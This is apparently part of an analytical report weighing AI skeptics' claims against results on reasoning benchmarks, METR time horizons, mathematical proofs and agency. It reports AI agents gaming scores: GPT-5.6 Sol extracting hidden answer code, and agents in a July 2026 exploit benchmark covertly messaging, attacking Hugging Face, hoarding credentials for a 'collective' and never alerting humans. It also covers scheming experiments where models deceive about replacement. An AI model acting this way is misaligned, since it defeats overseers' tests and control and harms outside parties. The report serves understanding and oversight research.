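| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | No more than 3% (o3, April 2025) | 24% (best 2025 competition entry); 90.4% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Under 1% | 7.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026); 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026); 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

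GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes the game to a model, returns the model's moves and controls what the model can remember between turns. At the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize gave every model the same plain setup and barred custom harnesses from the official ranking. It had good reason to bar them, since Claude Opus 4.6 with a hand-built harness scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on one they did not.

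OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) challenged this setup in July. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized long histories instead of cutting them off, the model's score rose from 7.8% to 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that harnesses made for the benchmark were still not allowed, but that general settings available to any customer were acceptable if the settings and the cost were reported.

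ARC Prize then published both kinds of score for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The Standard score is better for comparing companies, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. ARC Prize loosened a condition after a complaint, but the reason it gave would have been just as good in March, and it still reports the stricter score.

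Astra used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels, and with the adapter it met the paper's criterion. ARC Prize has not called it AGI. The format became public in March, so companies may have trained their models on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes a private set of puzzle games on which Opus 5's lead over its predecessor was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did well with common game mechanics but worse than the older model when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Nobody has shown that Anthropic trained for the test, and one private benchmark is weak evidence about Opus 5 and no evidence about Astra.

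### Does the rule make every new test fair?

Chollet announced that he would keep looking for tasks that people find easy and machines find hard, so issuing a new test is consistent with what he said. But a low score on it is not very informative, because the designers look for whatever machines still do badly, and the score at launch partly reflects how well they looked. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the further worry that the definition of intelligence behind the tests is so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that they measure aptitude at those puzzles and not general intelligence. Nicky Case and Nora Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a program that contains no neural network and costs a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. They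 take this as a sign of fluid reasoning in simple symbolic programs, but a critic of ARC could as easily take it as a sign that some of the puzzles need very little fluid reasoning.

The rule also gives no date, and nobody can observe that making such tasks has become "impossible", though anyone can observe how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months and ARC-AGI-3 less than six. In July, when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%, Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge, extrapolated from this trend in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* and guessed that models would saturate the test by the end of the year. They did so by 3 September.

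By Chollet's own rule, these shrinking intervals should make him think AGI is closer. A fourth version, on open-ended innovation, is planned. It would test his view better if he published a forecast alongside it of how long it will last, as he partly did for ARC-AGI-2.

### Kiwis that were smaller than average

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by researchers at Apple, tested how well models handle reworded arithmetic problems. The researchers turned 100 word problems from GSM8K, a widely used grade-school benchmark, into templates and generated 50 versions of each by changing names and numbers. Most of the 20 or more models did somewhat worse on the new versions, with average drops of 0.3 to 9.2 percentage points.

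Accuracy fell much more when the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell by 17.5 percentage points for o1-preview, the least affected model, and by about 65 for the worst-affected. The researchers suggested that language models are not capable of "genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate steps from their training text.

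Their design is good because anyone can generate fresh questions, which avoids the problem of leaked answers that weakened the retests of Marcus's frogs. But their conclusion goes beyond the results. Desi Ivanova and colleagues argued in 2025 that many of the small drops in score were within the range expected by chance, and that the new versions used larger numbers, which makes the arithmetic harder. Others pointed out that irrelevant details mislead people too, particularly in school problems, where pupils learn that every number is there for a reason.

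The falls in accuracy in the kiwi result were far too big to be explained by chance, and they show that the models of 2024 were easily distracted. But a model that still answers about three-quarters of the trick questions correctly is unreliable, and it is wrong to call it "not capable". If "genuine" reasoning means a procedure that never depends on wording, many people do not reason genuinely either.

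### Stacking blocks before and after o1

Kambhampati's group built the PlanBench test in 2022, soon after GPT-3. In its main puzzle, Blocksworld, a system must find a sequence of moves that rearranges stacks of blocks, one block at a time, and a program checks whether the plan works. A disguised version keeps the logic but replaces the names of the actions with unrelated words. A system that has learned the procedure should be able to solve both versions, while one that relies on familiar descriptions of blocks should fail the disguised one.

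By September 2024 the best ordinary language model solved about 63% of the plain problems, and none solved more than 5% of the disguised ones. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, then tested o1-preview, which solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. They called this a "quantum improvement" but far from a perfect score. The model solved only about 24% of plain problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, and it recognized about 27% of problems that had no solution. Conventional planning software solves the standard problems perfectly in a fraction of a second.

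The disguised problems predate o1, so citing o1's failures on them was fair. The harder problems came afterwards. A month later, in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), the same group said openly that it was elaborating the tests to keep them relevant for models like o1.

Kambhampati, one of the best-known proponents of the view that language models cannot plan, also changed his conclusion. The October paper describes ordinary language models as roughly "approximate retrievers" and o1 as something that seems to be "an approximate reasoner". He still recommended, as he had before o1, pairing a model with a separate program that checks its plans, because o1 gave no guarantee of being right. That advice follows from wanting a valid procedure. His record on the five questions is about the best among the skeptics.

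### The Tower of Hanoi

Apple researchers returned to the subject in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They compared reasoning models with near-identical models that answer without long reasoning, such as DeepSeek's R1 with V3, on four puzzles whose size they could increase step by step. On easy puzzles the ordinary models did as well or better, with less text. On medium ones the reasoning models did better. On hard ones the accuracy of both fell to zero, which the researchers took as a sign of fundamental limitations. Giving the models the solution method did not prevent this.

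The Tower of Hanoi drew more argument than any other puzzle. The player must move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move *n* discs, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disc to the target peg, then the *n* − 1 on top of it. This takes twice as many moves as *n* − 1 discs, plus one, so one, two, three and four discs take 1, 3, 7 and 15 moves, and *n* discs take 2^*n* − 1.

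The researchers asked for every move, but a model can write only so much in one answer. Suppose a move takes 10 tokens (the fragments in which models write) and the limit is 64,000 tokens. Twelve discs need 4,095 moves, or 40,950 tokens, but thirteen need 8,191 moves, or 81,910 tokens, which exceeds the limit. Even a model that understood the puzzle perfectly would score zero at thirteen discs.

Alex Lawsen made this objection in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he credited mostly to the AI model Claude Opus. He added that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so the models had been marked down for failing to solve them. That point is decisive for those puzzles. He also reported that models could write a short program that prints the Hanoi solution, but this is weak evidence because many textbooks contain that program.

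The length limit explains less than Lawsen's supporters have claimed. The models had already failed by the time the puzzle reached about ten discs. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens at the same rate. Even a model that worked out every move and then copied the list into its answer would have stayed well within the limit.

Small errors better explain many of these failures. The puzzle counts as failed if a single move is wrong. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right will complete eight discs 77% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time and twelve discs less than 2% of the time, though it uses the same method throughout. Some models also cut their answers short after writing that the full list of moves would be too long. Neither kind of failure seems to come from a missing concept.

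Marcus welcomed the Apple paper. He conceded that people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight discs, but argued that the point of a computer is to do such things without mistakes, as programs have done with this puzzle since the 1950s. He had applied the same standard when he argued against Shane Legg's definition of AGI. The Apple results support him on reliability over long procedures without tools, but they are weak evidence of a fundamental limit on reasoning.

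### From olympiad medals to the Riemann Hypothesis

Skeptics have fared worse in mathematics than in any other field, because answers are easy to mark and new problems are easy to find. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. That is a gold-medal score, which had been the subject of a bet years earlier. The problems were new, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

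FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems run by Epoch AI, was meant to stay difficult for much longer than it did. When it came out in November 2024, leading models solved under 2% of the problems. In December OpenAI claimed about 25% for o3, but a month later it emerged that the company had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of its problems, so a skeptic could fairly discount that score. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the hardest tier, and QbitAI reported that Epoch considered the tier saturated. Epoch had publicly issued a corrected version in June, after finding errors that affected 42% of all the problems, and the correction did not help anyone defend an earlier conclusion.

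Unsolved problems have no existing answers that could leak into a model's training data. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and OpenAI claims to have proved that they can. It released one proof in English and another in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every logical step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the two proofs did not match. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem.

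In October OpenAI published hundreds of further results and then claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied with that half. They had checked that the Lean code matched the problem, but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page proof, which OpenAI had not published. The other half remains unsolved.

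The largest claim came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified the proof. Volunteers had checked that the formal statement correctly expressed the conjecture, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independently written checkers accepted the proof.

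As of late November, the Riemann proof is verified and OpenAI's own committee has approved the Yang–Mills one. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the 20th, which nobody outside the team had yet checked. The Clay Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as unsolved that day. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* lists the institute's conditions for a prize, which include publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years. Those rules are old, so the institute is not moving the goalposts by waiting.

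Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis as soon as Alpöge and Claude found one. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted Riemann proof in 2050. It also quotes Yudkowsky, who wrote that people had named the hypothesis in advance as the canary for dangerously advanced AI. He should say who named it and when. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) did mention it, but in a story about an AI that converts the solar system into computers to find a proof.

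### What the mathematics proves about reasoning

If reasoning means getting right answers to new problems, the question of whether AI can reason is settled for mathematics. Skeptics turned to two fallback arguments within days of the Riemann proof.

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, define a proof as something that people can share and that gives them insight, which Alpöge's code does not. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at about 60,000 pages in ordinary language, and Alpöge admitted that his first figure of 250,000 was a joke. Philosophers made the same complaint about lack of insight in the 1970s, after a computer helped to prove the four-color theorem, and Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann problem partly because they expect a proof to require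 new mathematics. The objection was therefore reasonable before the AI proof appeared, although the timing of the new definition fits the charge that skeptics redefine terms once a machine succeeds. It concerns what mathematicians want from a proof and has little to do with whether the system that found this one can reason.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" and gave much of the credit to Alpöge and to Lean. He compared it to Deep Blue, a special-purpose feat that did not generalize. He is right that Alpöge mattered. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* describes how Alpöge chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, after which, in his words, Claude "far outpaced me". But human guidance can't explain most of OpenAI's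 October results, which came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report cited by Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

### "Not a plain language model"

Marcus's point about Lean is part of a wider argument that reasoning models succeed because they are no longer plain language models. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that o3 proved "architecture is everything" and that nobody could have got its scores by giving GPT-4 more computation. He thought o3 used a language model to guide a search through possible chains of reasoning, which gave it the ability to build new procedures that he had said was missing. Kambhampati's group put o1 in a new class, Large Reasoning Models.

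Opponents see a familiar trick when a system passes the test and the skeptic says he never meant that kind of system, even though it comes from the same companies and still writes text one fragment at a time.

A skeptic can fairly exempt a new system from an earlier criticism if the skeptic had already named what was missing and the new system has it. Chollet had been recommending program search guided by deep learning before o3 appeared, and he listed how o3 differed from what he had meant. Kambhampati had argued that a model that uses the same amount of computation on every token, however hard the question, cannot be reasoning in a principled way. o1 can use more computation on harder questions.

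The claim about architecture has held up less well. Chollet admitted he was speculating about how o3 worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1 with an account of its training. R1 is DeepSeek's ordinary language model, V3, with further training that rewards correct answers, and it has no separate search program. A sister model learned to write long chains of reasoning without the human-written examples that Chollet had thought such systems needed. The improvement came from a new way of training the same kind of network. Chollet was right that scaling up the 2019–2023 recipe was not enough, but anyone who said this kind of network could never do it was wrong.

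Lean's role does not support the stronger claim either. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts Lean's literal, rule-following checker with the statistical models that write the proofs. Lean rejects bad steps, but the steps came from Claude and Alpöge, and the 2025 olympiad models did not use Lean. Its checks let people trust proofs too long to read, and Marcus deserves some credit for saying in 2024 that methods with such checks would help mathematics more than other fields.

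Skeptics who say that "language models cannot reason" was true of GPT-4, and that o1 is a different thing, may be right about the past. But they do not always acknowledge that the claim no longer describes the products people now use, which are reasoning models. A legislator who hears the claim in 2026 will think it still applies to them.

Marcus expects what worked for the Riemann Hypothesis to be of little use in biology, business or robotics, where nothing like Lean can check each step. Events could refute this claim, and it would become a criterion if he named a date and a task in one of those fields.

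## Agency: what counts as a system acting on its own

Marcus's doubts about business and robotics are partly about whether an AI can complete a long job by itself. People call that ability "agency", but they also use the word for three other things.

Suppose a hotel sends a robot across town to fetch fifty clean towels. If the robot makes the whole trip without help, it has completed a long task unaided. If it finds a bridge closed and takes another, then finds the laundry shut and tries a different one, it is pursuing a goal across obstacles. If it also starts collecting spare batteries for the hotel's other robots, it has formed a goal that nobody gave it. If it feels a desire for the towels, it has a conscious intention. The manager can check for the first three by watching the robot, but not for the desire.

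A system can be an agent in one sense but not in another. A dishwasher runs for two hours unaided but does nothing about a blocked hose. A chess program adapts to its opponent's defense, but hardly anyone thinks it feels anything. Arguments about agency go wrong when someone offers evidence for one meaning and draws a conclusion about another. A risk advocate might show that a model can do a day's work alone and conclude that it has a will of its own. A skeptic might point out that a model feels nothing and conclude that it can't be pursuing anything, so nobody needs to guard against it.

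The AI industry adds to the confusion by calling a language model an "agent" whenever a program lets it run commands, read the results and choose its next step. A system can be an agent in this sense whatever one thinks about its goals.

### What skeptics said models could not do

In September 2019, Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in Scientific American that animals evolved a survival instinct and machines did not, so an intelligent machine would have no urge to dominate. Stuart Russell replied online that a robot told to fetch coffee would have a reason to stop people switching it off even without a survival instinct, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. LeCun answered that only very foolish engineers would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, an argument that relies on engineers' good sense as much as on the nature of machines.

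Emily Bender's claim that language models have no intent behind their words is about something else, and no long task could refute it.

In March 2023, LeCun argued that a language model's errors compound as its answer gets longer, a claim that long tasks could refute. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, an answer of *n* tokens has a (1 − *e*)^*n* chance of still being right. With *e* at 0.1%, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a one in 22,000 chance. LeCun allowed that training could make *e* smaller, but thought that only a different design could remove the problem.

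The formula in LeCun's argument assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake. This is roughly true when a model must write out a thousand moves of the Tower of Hanoi in one go. But an agent that runs its code, reads the error message and tries again can recover, so its chance of finishing depends on how often it detects its mistakes. Models that write one token at a time now complete tasks that take people many hours, which LeCun's argument gave little reason to expect.

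Marcus made a more modest prediction in January 2025. He wrote that companies would hype agents all year and that agents would remain far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Whether he was right depends on how reliable an agent has to be.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizons are the best public evidence on AI performance on long tasks. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR starts with over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to try the task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.

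The curve has the form *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a task that takes a person 30 minutes and a 99% chance on one that takes 73 seconds.

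This arithmetic illustrates Marcus's 2025 objection that succeeding half the time is not reliability. Nobody would say that an employee who failed half their assignments could do the job. Marcus is right that a two-hour horizon does not mean a user can hand over two hours of work and trust the result. He had held AI to this standard long before METR published its chart.

The objection is much weaker against the trend. If the steepness of the curve stays the same, doubling the 50% horizon also doubles the 80% and 99% horizons. METR has found very similar growth at 50% and 80% and expects the same at higher levels. It does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Marcus could fairly reply that the figure he cares about is still unmeasured.

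A model with a 50% success rate may still succeed or fail consistently on particular tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learned which tasks it always completed could rely on it for those. The human average is an imperfect measure too, because METR leaves out people's failed attempts.

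A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work alone. Models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that a model can do a person's job for a day, because METR compares models with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that its tasks were all software or research, and that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work.

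The growth is still very large. The table gives METR's estimates, which use two task sets.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Task set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 (2019) | About 2 seconds | Original |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 3.5 minutes | Revised |
| o3 (April 2025) | About 110 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 hours 17 minutes | Original |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes) | Original |
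| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours (range 5.3 to 66 hours) | Revised |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (2026) | At least 16 hours | Revised |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | 11.3, 71 or over 270 hours | Revised |

The o3 figure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), in which METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) revised the task set in January 2026 but re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models. Testing models as old as GPT-2 would have required major changes to the software that runs the tests. The two sets can give different results for the same model, as with GPT-5, which the revision put at over three and a half hours. The general direction of the table is therefore more reliable than the gap between any two rows.

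METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. In 2026, neither skeptics nor risk advocates could still use its chart to show whether progress had slowed or sped up.

METR (2026) gave three time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, over 270 hours if cheating counts as success, and 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400, if METR discards those attempts. METR endorsed none of these numbers. The test was meant to measure how long a task the model could complete, but the result depended on how hard it pursued a score by methods the testers had ruled out.

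### From paperclips to wanting

Risk advocates originally worried about machines that pursue goals. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's best-known example, an AI has the fixed goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It resists shutdown and uses up everything people need, because both help it make more paperclips. GPT-3, by contrast, continued whatever text it received and then stopped, so skeptics could reasonably ask what goals it had.

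In late 2023 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argued that AI was bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, for more or less the same reason that it showed little behavior that looked like wanting. He reasoned that a system that completes long tasks in a world full of surprises has to keep steering back towards the result. He called this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", meaning that it describes what a system does and not what it feels. His example was a chess program, which steers the game towards checkmate whatever its opponent does, as though it had a goal.

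Soares set a lower bar for agency than Bostrom had. Bostrom's paperclip maker never stops pursuing its one goal, while a system that wants in Soares's sense only has to get past obstacles, which he says a chess program already does to some extent. But he did not move the goalposts as this report defines it. When he wrote, METR's tests would have shown the best models handling tasks that take people a few minutes, so the results were not yet in, and his reason was as good then as it is now.

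A chess program that "wants" checkmate does not stop anyone from unplugging the computer, and a system that works hard until a task is finished may then stop. To get from this weaker kind of wanting to a catastrophe, a risk advocate must also claim that training gives models goals that their makers did not intend and that reach beyond the task. Soares and Yudkowsky argue for that claim in their book, but an ability to do long tasks does not establish it.

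Paul Christiano objected at the time that models were already doing longer and longer tasks without seeming to want anything, and that this should count as evidence against the worry. He asked for an example of a task that AI could not do until it became "want-y", and when Soares would change his mind. Skeptics usually complain that risk advocates never provide such a criterion.

Later evidence has favored Soares on the narrower point. In 2024 OpenAI gave o1 a hacking exercise in which the target program had failed to start. The model found a way into the system that managed the test and used it to get the answer. By 2026 the models that could complete the longest tasks also went furthest in circumventing rules. But developers had trained these models on tasks with checkable results, which rewards persistence and also makes models better at long tasks. That training could explain why both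 tendencies grew together, without any deeper link between ability and wanting.

### What the agents did to Hugging Face

The incident of July 2026 is the best test case because nobody staged it. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent had to use a specified flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could see what the models could do.

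The fullest outside account comes from two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave one another messages. In less than a week, the agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share models and data. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model that OpenAI had never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

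Many of the agents had impossible assignments. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified flaw, though this was unintended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the flag without using the flaw. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded from it that an automated scorer would check how they had found the flag. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, so they could have submitted the flag and passed. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool the check they expected, and many of them attacked Hugging Face in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

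Words such as "concluded" and "hope" are shorthand for what the agents wrote in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in information about the scorer, 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 in helping other agents. About 60% seemed motivated mainly by the scorer. These figures are approximate because the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, do the sorting and lacked time to check it carefully.

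Many of the agents wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their assignment, and one went on, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This contradicts the first half of an early report by Fortune (2026), which said in late July that the AI "didn't know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". One agent refused to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher under false pretenses. Between three and six considered alerting a human, but none tried to.

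### Which kind of agency the incident supports

The incident most clearly supports the claim that AI agents can keep pursuing a goal despite obstacles. For days, they found another route whenever one failed, and they continued past barriers that OpenAI had built to stop them. Anyone who said that language models only predict text, meaning they could not behave this way, was wrong.

The Hugging Face incident also gives some support to the claim that AI agents can do long tasks unaided. The agents divided up work, and those near the end of their runs handed their notes to successors. But they never found a general way to fool the scorer, and their work did not improve their results. The AI got into Hugging Face but did not find what it was looking for, although Scott Alexander had written in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, before the investigators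 reported, that it "got everything it wanted".

Whether the agents formed goals that nobody gave them is less clear. OpenAI's technical report describes their actions as a byproduct of trying to solve the tests. If so, people supplied the goal and the agents chose only the means, as when the hotel's robot breaks a window to reach the towels. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began gathering access and credentials for what they called the "collective". Some risked or gave up their chance of passing so that others could learn something. One that had a large budget left wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

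Nobody had told these agents to serve a collective during this test, but they probably did not invent the goal from nothing. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams and thinks the unauthorized messaging grew out of that training. It also lists agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of the incident. The incident is partial evidence that agents can pursue goals nobody gave them, but it does not show a lasting aim that a model keeps from one task to the next, which most theories of an AI takeover require. The agents' willingness to end their own runs also fits badly with Russell's coffee robot, although an agent that cares about a group's success may have no reason to protect itself.

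The incident doesn't show whether the agents had conscious intentions. An agent that discovered the message board wrote "OH MY GOD!", but the models learned to write from human text, where such exclamations are common.

By contrast, the two writers in Breakthrough Journal see little evidence that the agents were "acting of their own volition". They argue that training had rewarded undetected cheating and that OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, huge computing budgets and a poorly secured environment. OpenAI's own findings support much of this. Complex cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs, and the training reinforced it.

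But explaining how the agents learned a behavior does not rule out that they were pursuing a goal. The same writers point out that people also learn by imitating others and repeating what works, and nobody concludes from this that people have no aims. "Volition" could mean conscious intention, for which there is no evidence, or having goals that nobody gave them, for which there is some. The writers' practical advice does not depend on whether the agents had volition, because they also say that software can do terrible damage without being autonomous.

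Some risk advocates have drawn too much from the incident. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote in a personal capacity that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody has a way to measure that distance, and she acknowledged that the agents had not tried very hard to be sneaky. Her prediction that leading agents would probably be capable, within six months, of setting up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company was more useful. That period ends in February 2027. Because she said "capable", a well-designed test could refute her, but the absence of such an operation by then would not.

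Alexander made a better argument when he answered the economist Tyler Cowen, whom he took to be reassured by how little harm the attack did. Alexander compared this to a patient who learns he has early cancer and feels better because the first symptom is only a mild cough. A mild first case shows that a danger is real without showing how bad later cases will be. The comparison works only if AI agents become more dangerous over time, as cancer does, which Alexander infers from the steady improvement of the models. Big Technology takes a middle position. It describes the incident as a glimpse of what people fear, with agents working together "in pursuit of a testing goal", but calls any percentage for the chance of human extinction guesswork.

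### Did the set-up ask for it?

Before July 2026, most evidence that AI systems might scheme came from laboratory experiments. Researchers typically give a model a goal, let it discover that someone plans to replace or retrain it, and leave it an opportunity to deceive them. Some models do, and some of those deny it afterwards.

Skeptics object that the model was completing a scenario the researchers wrote. Models are trained on many stories about treacherous machines, and if a model is also told to achieve its goal at any cost, deceiving people is close to following instructions.

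Researchers reply that in some experiments, removing the strong instruction makes the deception rarer but does not eliminate it. They also compare the experiments to crash tests, which are useful even though nobody drives into a concrete block on purpose. A company with millions of users will sooner or later create similar conditions by accident.

The replies show that a model can behave this way, but not how often it will. In its June evaluation, METR said that the prompts and the wording of a task could influence how often a model cheats. A rate of deception from one experiment is therefore very weak evidence of how often models deceive in ordinary use, and anyone who quotes it should describe the set-up.

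The Hugging Face incident weakens the objection that agents misbehave because their prompts invite it. The agents' instructions said to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, and nobody had planted a temptation. The set-up still mattered. Most of the trouble began with impossible tasks, and OpenAI's usual safeguards, which were off, would probably have blocked many of the actions. According to an article in Breakthrough Journal, every high-profile incident has involved models under test, and there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. This should reassure people who use chatbots at work, but it is less reassuring about the laboratories, where companies run their most capable models before anyone else has seen them.

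METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR added that it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide their misbehavior. On this reasoning, both more and less misbehavior can be grounds for worry, which makes this kind of evidence a problem for risk advocates too.

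METR explained its reasoning in advance, so critics could not fairly accuse it of moving the goalposts later. It also said that deep access to a company's internal systems would help to tell an honest model from a careful one. But a skeptic can fairly point out that, without that access, nothing researchers could observe from outside would count as good news.

When Wijk and colleagues went to OpenAI to investigate, they had more access than outsiders usually get, but their agreement with the company barred them from examining whether an agent's misbehavior comes from particular training runs, or whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. These are the questions that matter most here, and according to The Decoder, METR wants independent researchers to investigate them.

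## General intelligence: definitions, bets and scored forecasts

Understanding, reasoning and agency are separate abilities, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Anyone who says AGI has arrived, or is decades away, is making a claim about all three. The claim depends on which tasks count and whom the machine has to match, and people have rarely agreed on either. Scott Alexander joked in 2022 that the definition "has to be re-invented every time the topic comes up", in a post that Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus* reproduces in part.

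### Definitions with dates

| Who | When | Condition for AGI | What would settle it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's charter | 2018 | Highly autonomous systems outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Comparing machines with workers, job by job |
| Marcus | 2022 | Flexible and general, as resourceful and reliable as human intelligence | Error rates, once someone says which humans to compare |
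| OpenAI | February 2023 | Generally smarter than humans | No agreed test |
| Legg | 2023 | Better than typical people at virtually all cognitive tasks | Giving ordinary people the same tests |
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | October 2023 | Competent at nearly any information task that people can put into words and score | Benchmarks, which they thought the models of 2023 had passed |
| OpenAI and Microsoft, as reported | December 2024 | About $100 billion in profits | The company's accounts |
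| Chollet | December 2024 | Nobody can create tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI | Test designers trying and failing |

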